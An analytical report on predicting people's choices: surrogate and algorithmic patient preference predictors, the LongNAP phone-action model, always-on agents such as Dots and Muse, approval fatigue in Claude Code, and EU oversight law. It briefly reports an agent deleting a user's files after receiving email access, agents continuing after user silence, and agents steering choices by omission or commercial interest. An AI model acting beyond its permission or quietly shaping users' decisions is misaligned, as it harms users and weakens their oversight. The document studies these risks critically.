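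These percentages make relatives look better informed than they are. In a study of 200 pairs with the same main title as the 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted choices about stroke treatment with 76.5% accuracy. On every question, they would have done better by always giving the more common answer. (The last row is worked out from the overall average.)

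| Choice | Surrogates right | Always the more common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Surgical clot removal or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Joining an adaptive trial or the drug | 49% | 58% |

The researchers also calculated kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. The relatives knew which treatments are popular but very little about how the patient differed from other people.

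Part of the reason is that people project their own wishes. Surrogates interviewed for *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not fully set aside their own. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 people about imaginary patients. Respondents who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for someone else. Even when a patient's directive asked for such treatment, respondents were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient had dementia.

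Relatives also overestimate how much they know. More than 80% of the 667 Swiss adults in Meier and colleagues' study felt that they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. On average, they correctly predicted those wishes for 1.9 of three medical treatments, though those who felt surer were more often right.

### Two kinds of predictor

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested whether a rule that ignored the individual could predict patients' choices as well as relatives acting as surrogates. The rule, based on what most Americans want, predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the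 time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both scores are well above the 68% average for surrogates, probably because these scenarios were easier.

That rule was an early version of the patient preference predictor, which Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in full in 2014. It would work as follows:

1. Survey a large sample of the public about their age, sex, religion and other characteristics, and about the treatment they would want in various situations.
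2. Use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which preferences.
3. When a patient can't decide, enter that patient's characteristics and medical situation, and estimate the chance that they would want the treatment.

Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version, the P4, which would be a language model fine-tuned on text by or about one patient, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and earlier treatment decisions. Ideally, the patient would also have answered questions about treatment, or chosen between imaginary options that force a trade-off, such as between a longer life and a less restricted one. Developers could give these answers more weight by repeating them in training. Relatives could supply information too. The model would predict which treatment the patient would choose, how certain the patient would be, and how much the patient would want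 the family involved.

A personalised model could in principle identify someone whose wishes are unusual for their age and background, which the survey version can't do. Identifying such people is also the hardest part of individual prediction, and the digital twins in earlier studies often failed at it.

### What the tests have found

According to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), nobody had finished and formally tested a P4 of this kind by April 2026. Researchers had tested simpler systems.

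| Test | People | Choice predicted | Best accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and colleagues (2025) | 1,811 Swiss adults | Whether to have CPR | 70.6% | About 63% |
| Cheng and colleagues (2026), cancer | 50 synthetic patients | One of two treatments | 70.5% | 50% (coin toss) |
| Cheng and colleagues (2026), kidneys | 605 synthetic patients | One of two transplants | 80.0% | 50% (coin toss) |

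The Swiss study, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), is the most informative because it used real people and compared the models' predictions with those of participants' partners. Starke and colleagues trained three models, one on demographic facts, one on information that medical records usually contain, and one on richer data about personal preferences. Each model predicted whether someone would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped, and all three were more accurate than the partners.

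The abstract gives no baseline, but 63.3% of Meier and colleagues' smaller sample from the same Swiss survey wanted CPR. Always guessing yes would be right about 63% of the time, and the best model was about seven points more accurate than that. Partners could also answer "don't know", while a program always has to guess, which may have made the partners look slightly less accurate. Code & Cure, a podcast that discussed the study, says that age and sex were stronger predictors than personal values or medical history, which would mean the models relied mainly on demographic traits.

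In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues used synthetic patients, whose choices a computer generated from a statistical analysis of real patients' choices. In the cancer study, they gave 28 of each patient's choices to GPT-4 and had it predict 20 more. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost. In a separate experiment, accuracy was 53% with five earlier choices, barely better than a coin toss, and 64% with ten.

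*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the kidney study by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, found that GPT-4 was 75.5% accurate when given one earlier choice and 80.0% accurate when given five. It's unclear how much of this accuracy reflects knowledge of the individual. A coin toss is a weak baseline if one kidney was often plainly better than the other, and the study doesn't report GPT-4's score without any earlier choices. The patients were also synthetic, so they lacked the fears and second thoughts that make real patients hard to predict. Neither study asked relatives to predict the same choices.

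Earp and colleagues are more optimistic because of the simulations built from two-hour interviews, whose normalised accuracy was about 85% in an earlier version of that study. They add that accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the surrogates' scores are not normalised. Retest agreement was about 80%, so the simulations predicted about 68% of answers, the same as relatives in the 2006 review. This removes the simulations' apparent advantage, but it doesn't show that they and relatives are equally good, because the questions were different.

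Better data may be hard to find. On a BMJ blog, a team that hoped to build a predictor for resuscitation decisions describes getting stuck on whether to train it to predict the order in a patient's records or the order the patient would have wanted. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' records agreed with their stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. A model trained on such records would learn to predict what doctors tend to write down.

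### Would it help families?

Even a predictor no more accurate than relatives could be useful, because some patients have no one to speak for them and surrogates are often considerably distressed by being responsible for a decision about someone's life. In the woman's case, a prediction might also help her husband and parents settle their disagreement.

In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using a predictor, but many thought that surrogates should decide how to use it. Some worried that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. The other five would not use a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen.

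An accurate predictor could also make a surrogate's position harder. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that families and doctors might feel morally or legally bound to follow its prediction, even when they think another treatment would be better for the patient. If a model estimates an 8% chance that a woman would want to stay on a ventilator and her son keeps her on it anyway, he may find that harder to live with than not knowing what she would have wanted.

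Earp and colleagues reply that the predictor should only be advisory, and that families could choose not to see its output. An advisory role protects the family's authority but limits the gain in accuracy, because relatives who follow the model only when its prediction matches their own view will make the same decisions as before.

### The wrong kind of reason

Critics of the survey-based predictor object that it would treat patients according to what other people want. Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in his situation, the model would predict that he would refuse too. The prediction may well be right, but his ancestry and education would not be his reasons for refusing, and he might be offended to learn that doctors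 had used them to decide his treatment.

The objection is strongest when a group's preferences reflect how others have treated it. Earp and colleagues list insurance status among the facts a survey might collect. People with poor insurance may say they would refuse expensive treatment because they fear leaving their families in debt. A hospital that withheld treatment on that basis would be treating the effect of an injustice as evidence of what patients want.

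Using the patient's own words partly answers this objection. But a language model has also learned from millions of other people, and it may predict their typical views when the patient's emails don't mention ventilators. Critics also object that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues call this a double standard, because if a patient recently told a relative what they want and the relative reports it correctly, nobody objects that the relative doesn't understand why.

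That comparison shows that a surrogate need not understand the patient's reasons, but it doesn't make predictions equivalent to reports. The relative in the example is passing on something the patient said about the decision, while a model that infers the same preference from shopping records and old posts has no such statement to pass on. The difference would be smaller if the model could point to a relevant statement. In one example that Earp and colleagues quote, the model finds a 1990 email in which a man wrote about a friend's father who couldn't communicate after a stroke, and said he himself would never want to be kept alive like that. His family could read the email and judge for themselves how much weight to give it, relying on the model only to find the email and not to predict his choice.

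### Preferences that change

People often adapt to conditions they once thought unbearable. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2025), a clinician considers a young person who says that life without legs would not be worth living. The clinician points out that some people report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury than before it. A model trained on what the young person wrote would reflect the earlier view, as would an advance directive or a parent who remembered the remark.

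Most patients' preferences about end-of-life care are fairly stable, but about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*. Earp and colleagues reply that every method has this problem, and that a model could use data from the patient's last few weeks, while an advance directive may be years old. This is fair, but no data from before a stroke can show how someone would have adapted to its effects. It is also unclear what substituted judgment requires here, because a patient who could decide might refuse treatment on the first day and accept it a year later.

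Preferences can also rest on mistakes. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues point out that people often know little about survival rates after CPR, so their stated choice may differ from what they would want if they knew the odds. Even a model that predicted the stated choice perfectly would reproduce the mistake.

Earp and colleagues now accept that a predictor should aim at treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even where the patient would have chosen otherwise. For example, if a patient would have refused a drip because of a morbid fear of needles, doctors should not withhold it for that reason. This makes the predictor more appealing but harder to test, because existing studies score models against people's stated choices. A model that corrected for irrational fears would score worse. Someone would also have to decide which choices to correct, which is easy for a fear of needles but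 harder for a lifelong distrust of hospitals, which might be a phobia or a considered view.

### Nobody agreed to be modelled

Training a predictor on private messages requires permission. Earp and colleagues would ideally ask people while they are well whether they want a predictor, what data it may use and how much weight it should have against their relatives' views. Someone could, for instance, allow medical records but exclude social media. Developers could also run the model on a local computer to keep private data inside the hospital.

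Prior consent answers the objection for patients who give it. But the people who most need a predictor are those who left no instructions, and people who never got round to writing a directive may not get round to authorising a model either. Earp and colleagues list four options for these patients, without choosing among them: ask the surrogate for permission, use only public information, go ahead without permission, or don't use a predictor.

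Relying on the surrogate's permission seems reasonable for medical records, which surrogates may already need to see. It seems less reasonable for years of private messages, which patients may have kept from those same relatives. The survey-based predictor needs much less personal information, an advantage that could outweigh a small loss of accuracy.

Critics also ask why people willing to answer questions for a model shouldn't write an advance directive instead. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns have failed to persuade most people to write one, and they cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead changes decisions at the end of life.

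### If the model were right 95% of the time

Suppose a model predicts patients' choices correctly 95% of the time and their daughters do so 70% of the time. No existing system is close to this, but the example separates the question of accuracy from the question of who should decide. In 100 yes-or-no decisions, the model is wrong in 5 and the daughters in 30. If none of their mistakes coincide, they disagree 35 times and the model is right in 30 of those cases, or about 86%. If some mistakes do coincide, the model is right in an even larger share of the disagreements. A daughter who wants her father to get the treatment he would have chosen should therefore usually follow the model, unless she knows something relevant that is missing from the model's data.

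If the 95% came from the usual kind of test, which compares predictions with what people said while they were well, the model would be less accurate about what patients want now. Suppose that 30% of patients would now give the opposite answer, and that neither the model nor the daughters can tell which ones. The model would then match 68% of patients' present wishes (0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3), and the daughters would match 58%. A daughter who had watched her father's views change during his illness could close much of that gap.

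If the 95% held up, the father's autonomy would not be a clear reason to reject the model, because he isn't making the decision in either case. His daughter's choice is her own, however well she knows him, and it would give him treatment he would have refused more often than the model would. If he never said who should decide, it is hard to see what he loses when she defers to the more accurate prediction.

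A father who chose his daughter as his surrogate does lose something if a model overrules her. Some people name a relative because they expect that person to guess their wishes best. Others want that person to decide, even if the decision differs from the one they would have made. If the father is in the second group, following the model sets aside his actual choice of who decides in favour of a treatment choice he only would have made. According to a study that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. This suggests that most people care more about getting the right treatment, but a policy of always following the model would wrong a sizeable minority.

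The daughter might also lose something, since deciding can be a last act of care. Shalowitz and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether making these decisions is on balance good or bad for families. She can also explain her decision to the rest of the family and reconsider it if her father's condition changes. These are reasons to keep her involved, but they don't show that she should ignore the forecast.

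The case would be different if the father were awake. If doctors used the model instead of asking their patients, 95 out of 100 would get the treatment they would have chosen, but none would have made the decision themselves. A surgeon who is certain that a patient will agree to an operation must still ask, because the patient has to give consent, and a prediction that they would is not consent. Relying on predicted consent is therefore harder to justify when software acts for people who could be asked than when a patient can't answer.

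Being asked also gives people a chance to work out what they want. At a conference of the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law (2025), one speaker argued that autonomy is valuable partly because it lets people sort through their preferences, not only because it helps satisfy them. An unconscious patient can't do this, so predicting their choice doesn't take that chance away.

A predictor could be more useful before the patient loses the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that a model draft a person's advance directive, which the person would then correct and approve. Errors would do little harm if the person noticed them, and any predictions the person agreed to would become their own decisions. The main danger is that people would sign the draft without reading it, as they often do with forms.

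## Phone use and the agents that act on a person's behalf

Most of the predictors so far deal with one kind of choice, but a phone records, in order, thousands of small choices that a person makes for their own reasons. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) describes LongNAP, a model trained on such records to predict what a particular person will do next on their phone.

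The records came from an earlier project that continually took screenshots of people's phones. Shaikh and colleagues chose 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day over four weeks in spring 2021. This gave them 1.9 million screenshots covering about 1,800 hours. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, converted the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, such as opening an app or scrolling through a page. Some descriptions are wrong, and those errors carry over into the predictions.

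LongNAP receives a person's last 16 actions and predicts the next eight, which take about two minutes. It works in two steps:

1. Recall similar episodes. LongNAP writes a short note about what the person seems to be doing, then uses the note to search a memory of earlier notes and actions.
2. Predict. It revises the note using what it found and lists the next eight actions.

Suppose a researcher has just opened critical reviews of a paper. The search might find notes that this person puts off writing, uses the messaging app Slack and divides work among coauthors. LongNAP would then predict that the researcher will look through the latest experiments and message the coauthors on Slack.

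The person's next actions serve as the correct answers, so nobody has to label the data. In training, LongNAP makes four predictions for the same moment, and another language model scores each from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what the person did. Training then makes predictions like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A version running on someone's own device could wait two minutes and record what the person does. The researchers used recordings from 2021, so they could find the next actions later in the log.

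They trained a separate LongNAP for each person on the first two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth.

| Method | Average similarity to what the person did |
|---|---|
| Small open model, recent actions only | 0.18 |
| Same model, fine-tuned on the person's actions | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, recent actions only | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash with similar past episodes | 0.27 |
| LongNAP | 0.38 |

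About 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, which roughly means it got the main activity right but may have missed details or the exact order. Shaikh and colleagues had LongNAP make 20 predictions for each moment and measured its confidence by how closely they agreed. For the most confident tenth, the share scoring at least 0.5 rose to about 26%.

These figures are better than they look, because a random guess among the thousands of things a person could do next would almost never match. But in practice, habit rules out most of those things. For example, one participant used the phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. LongNAP scored 0.46 for this person, one of its two best results, and Gemini scored 0.42 without any special training. The study did not include a simple baseline, such as repeating what the person did at the same time the day before, so it is hard to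 tell how much of the score comes from routine.

LongNAP also had an advantage over the other methods because the same language model scored it in training and in the final test, so it could have learned to make predictions that model tends to score highly. Two of the researchers compared predictions by hand and preferred LongNAP's 79% of the time, which reduces this concern, though a check by outsiders would be better.

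Information about the individual seems to matter much more in predicting phone use than in chess. A single LongNAP trained on ten people averaged about 0.26 on five others, and personal versions averaged 0.38 for the same five. The two tests may not have covered the same weeks, so the difference is approximate.

The results are weak evidence about decisions that people think over. LongNAP can score well by predicting that someone will return to a banking app, even if it cannot predict whether they will take out a loan there.

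### Other people on the screen

The screenshots included messages and social media, so they must also have captured other people's messages and posts. A friend who sends someone a photo or a confession has not agreed to have it used to model that person. One of the search notes that LongNAP generated for its own use contained other people's first names.

Shaikh and colleagues discuss the user's privacy at length and suggest running such models on the user's own device, but they do not discuss the friend's privacy. Keeping everything on the device would protect the friend from the company that made the model, but the user's model could still learn how the friend behaves.

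### From predicting to acting

Shaikh and colleagues also released SleepWalk, a simple assistant that passes LongNAP's predictions to a program that carries them out on a computer. If only a quarter of the most confident predictions are roughly right, most of the actions such an assistant took unasked would be mistakes.

Better accuracy would not solve the whole problem, because a log of past behaviour does not show which habits a person endorses. The researchers point out that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want a model that helps them do it. If LongNAP correctly predicted that this person would spend the evening watching videos, an assistant that started the first one would be acting on a habit they may wish they didn't have.

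The agents launched in 2026 mostly work from people's messages, stated goals and connected accounts instead of predicting a person's next tap. Meta announced Muse on 8 September, and OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus subscription worldwide in December, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

Both can start work that nobody has requested. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) explains that a Dot has its own computer in the cloud and looks for ways to help by reading the apps a person has connected. It can also run scheduled checks between conversations, though *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) notes that this background work is read-only. One early tester's Dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved.

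Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that keeps working after users close the app, makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details they have mentioned only once. It can fill in forms and negotiate on their behalf. A separate program called Sentinel allows or blocks each action, or refers it to the user.

| Agent | Without asking each time | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | Reads connected apps, runs scheduled checks, looks for better deals | Purchases, refund requests |
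| Muse | Continues long tasks, makes suggestions, carries out lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised | Purchases, emails |

Ortiz (2026) confirms in *Dots opens up* that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval. OpenAI's earlier 2025 agent could in some cases continue if the user gave no feedback, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. Continuing after silence amounts to predicting that the user would say yes, which is harder to justify for a user who can be asked again than for an unconscious patient.

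Approval also protects people only from things the agent proposes. OpenAI suggests having a Dot watch for apartments that match a person's budget and preferences. If it wrongly predicts that the person would hate ground-floor flats and leaves them out, the person will not be asked to approve the omission. An agent can therefore influence a choice considerably even if it asks permission before every action.

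A company might have reasons to use that influence. Meta is exploring ways to earn money from commerce in Muse, its AI agent, and a commission on what people buy would give it an interest in which options the agent presents. The EU's ban on manipulative AI would apply only in cases of significant harm. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the agent carries no advertising, and Meta says it does not give its advertising systems people's conversations with Muse.

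### Trusting an agent one helped to make

People might keep more control by helping to design the agent that represents them. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the UK, on decisions about household energy. Household energy is a useful subject because many people have no settled views on it and would gladly let software manage their tariffs.

Each participant completed a survey about their values, personality and home, and a language model turned the responses into a description of the participant. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description, answered three test questions and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed much, the description was updated and the agent tried again. Participants and agents later answered a new set of questions separately, and participants did not see how well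 the answers matched.

Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. On the new questions, some agents took the same side as their person every time and others hardly ever did. People sometimes chose neither side, but the agents never did. One question was about charging electric cars more slowly when there is little renewable power. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour and the person against.

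The agents did best on questions where most people gave the same answer, which an agent could get right without knowing anything about the individual. But each participant saw only one agent, so none of them could notice that the agents all gave similar answers. Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". By the end of the interview, most people had seen their agent corrected until it agreed with them, and they may have valued it more because they had helped make it. They may also have accepted general statements as personal ones, as people do with horoscopes.

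Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own, and a few changed their minds. This could be a benefit. One man, for example, realised that he objected to other companies controlling his appliances, not to automation itself. But such changes also make accuracy hard to define, because an agent can come to match a person by changing that person's view.

The study is too small to show how common overtrust is. It also had no comparison group of people who received a ready-made agent, so it cannot show that taking part caused the trust. People's answers to unfamiliar questions vary from week to week, and Fell did not measure how often participants gave the same answer when asked again. This variation would explain some of the mismatches, but not why the agents' errors on car charging all went in the same direction.

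All the participants initially wanted an agent that would give advice and act only with explicit permission. Fell doubts that this would be enough, because the participants wanted an agent so that they could avoid checking such things themselves.

### How approval becomes a formality

If an agent makes 100 requests and 95 deserve approval, someone who approves them all will be right 95% of the time but catch none of the bad requests. Someone who reads the requests more suspiciously might refuse four of the five bad ones but also ten good ones.

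| Reviewer | Right decisions | Bad requests caught | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 95 of 100 | 0 of 5 | $1,000 |
| Reads suspiciously | 89 of 100 | 4 of 5 | $250 |

The last column is based on a cost of $200 for approving a bad request and $5 for refusing a good one. The suspicious reviewer is right less often but loses much less money. Day to day, though, saying yes is quick and nearly always turns out fine, so people have little reason to keep reading the requests.

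The best published figures come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked permission before running commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were fine, so a 97% approval rate does not by itself prove that people were careless. Testing whether people read the requests requires including some that they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

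Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers were also working in a test environment, not on projects they cared about. Even after a fairly large correction for both, people would still have approved most of the dangerous commands.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Expertise reduces it but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group rated 82% and 45% correctly. Correct suggestions helped the radiologists, which explains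 part of the gap in each group, but radiologists who judged every scan independently would have shown little or no gap.

Automatic approval also makes an agent's predictions look more accurate than they are. If a user says yes to everything, the company will record every prediction as correct. An agent that learns from those records will then treat its own guesses as the user's preferences.

### What European law requires of a human reviewer

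Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

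European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a company can't avoid the restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, which predicted how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling matters for predictions about individuals beyond credit scoring, because it means a company can be responsible for a decision when it only made the prediction.

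It is less clear how to show that a lender draws strongly on a score. As with Claude Code, a high rate of agreement between the lender's decisions and the score would not be enough. A regulator would need to know what a loan officer does when a score is plainly wrong.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with the design of the system. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that companies use for hiring or credit scoring, and requires that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to:

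- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

The act requires that reviewers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not change what they do after dozens of requests. Testing reviewers with deliberately wrong outputs would provide better evidence that the oversight works.

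Neither the GDPR nor the EU AI Act gives much protection to someone whose own agent makes small decisions badly. Buying the wrong television is unlikely to count as a significant effect under Article 22 of the GDPR, and most shopping and scheduling assistants probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. So whether users can review decisions using their own judgment and change the outcome depends mainly on how companies design the agents.

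### Asking only when it matters

Meta executives told Axios that Muse does not ask users to approve every small action because people who have to do so may start approving without thinking.

A simple formula shows when a request is worth making. Let p be the chance that the user would object to the action, L the loss if it goes ahead anyway, d the chance that the user notices the problem when asked, and c the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile if

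d × p × L > c.

Suppose a purchase has a 2% chance of being unwanted, the mistake would cost $300, and interrupting the user to ask for approval costs $1 in time and annoyance. If the user would notice half of all bad requests, asking saves $3 on average, which is more than the interruption costs. If the user would notice only 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers, asking saves $0.82 and isn't worth the interruption. Frequent requests seem to make users notice a smaller share of the bad ones, so each unnecessary request makes the necessary ones less useful.

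Anthropic's data give some support to asking users for approval less often. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands. People may pay more attention to plans because they are rarer and bigger decisions, but plans may also need more changes. Asking less often would not be enough, because the testers missed more than four in five of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

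An agent also has to work out which decisions matter. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers, but nearly everyone would agree that those commands were dangerous. There is no such agreement about whether to accept a particular invitation. A message to a former partner costs nothing to send and may matter more to someone than a $500 purchase. Deciding when to ask is therefore another individual prediction, and an agent that misjudges what a person cares about may go wrong on the decisions it doesn't ask about. Letting users list subjects the agent must always ask about would help, at least for the ones they can foresee.

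### Deciding before seeing the prediction

People who make a choice before seeing an agent's can compare the two. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people chose how to change meals with help from a simulated AI. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked. Taken together, the three designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. People also liked the most effective designs least, which is a problem for a company that wants them to keep using its product.

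Fell's interviews suggest that answering a question before seeing an agent's answer helps people notice where the two differ, but they still have to care about the difference. Participants answered each test question first, so one of them noticed that the agent had missed her reluctance about a proposal she was evenly split on. Others saw that the agent's answer differed from their own and decided they liked it better.

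An agent could ask people to make a few important decisions, and a small random sample of the rest, before seeing its suggestions. Asking them to decide everything first would remove the point of having an agent. A Dot could, for example, occasionally ask how someone wants to answer an invitation before showing them its draft. The random sample would also give an unbiased measure of how well the agent predicts that person, since its suggestions could not have influenced the answers. If the agent matched only 60% of them, the user would have a good reason to stop approving its drafts unread.

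### Making decisions easy to undo

If people can easily reverse an agent's actions, its mistakes matter less and it needs to ask users less often. Muse shows users a full record of what it has done and plans to do. Some purchases made with it come with free returns, and returning an unwanted jacket is easier than predicting whether the buyer will like it.

People often leave things as they are. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Many kept both the contribution rate and the fund that the company had picked for them, although they could have changed them at any time and few employees hired earlier had chosen that combination. People will probably respond similarly to an agent that renews a subscription and mentions it in a long activity log, and a company may count the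 lack of complaints as approval.

An undo option would work better if the agent pointed out the few actions it was least sure about instead of listing everything it had done. A weekly message showing three doubtful purchases, with a button to return each one, would take much less effort to review than a full log. Companies could test whether users keep reading such a message after a few months, again by including a mistake on purpose.

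Some actions cannot be undone. Axios mentions a Meta employee whose agent, made by another developer, deleted files from her computer after she gave it access to her email. An agent can allow time to reverse some actions by keeping deleted files for a month or holding an email for an hour before sending it. It can't take back a secret it has shared, so it should ask the person first, however sure it is of their answer.
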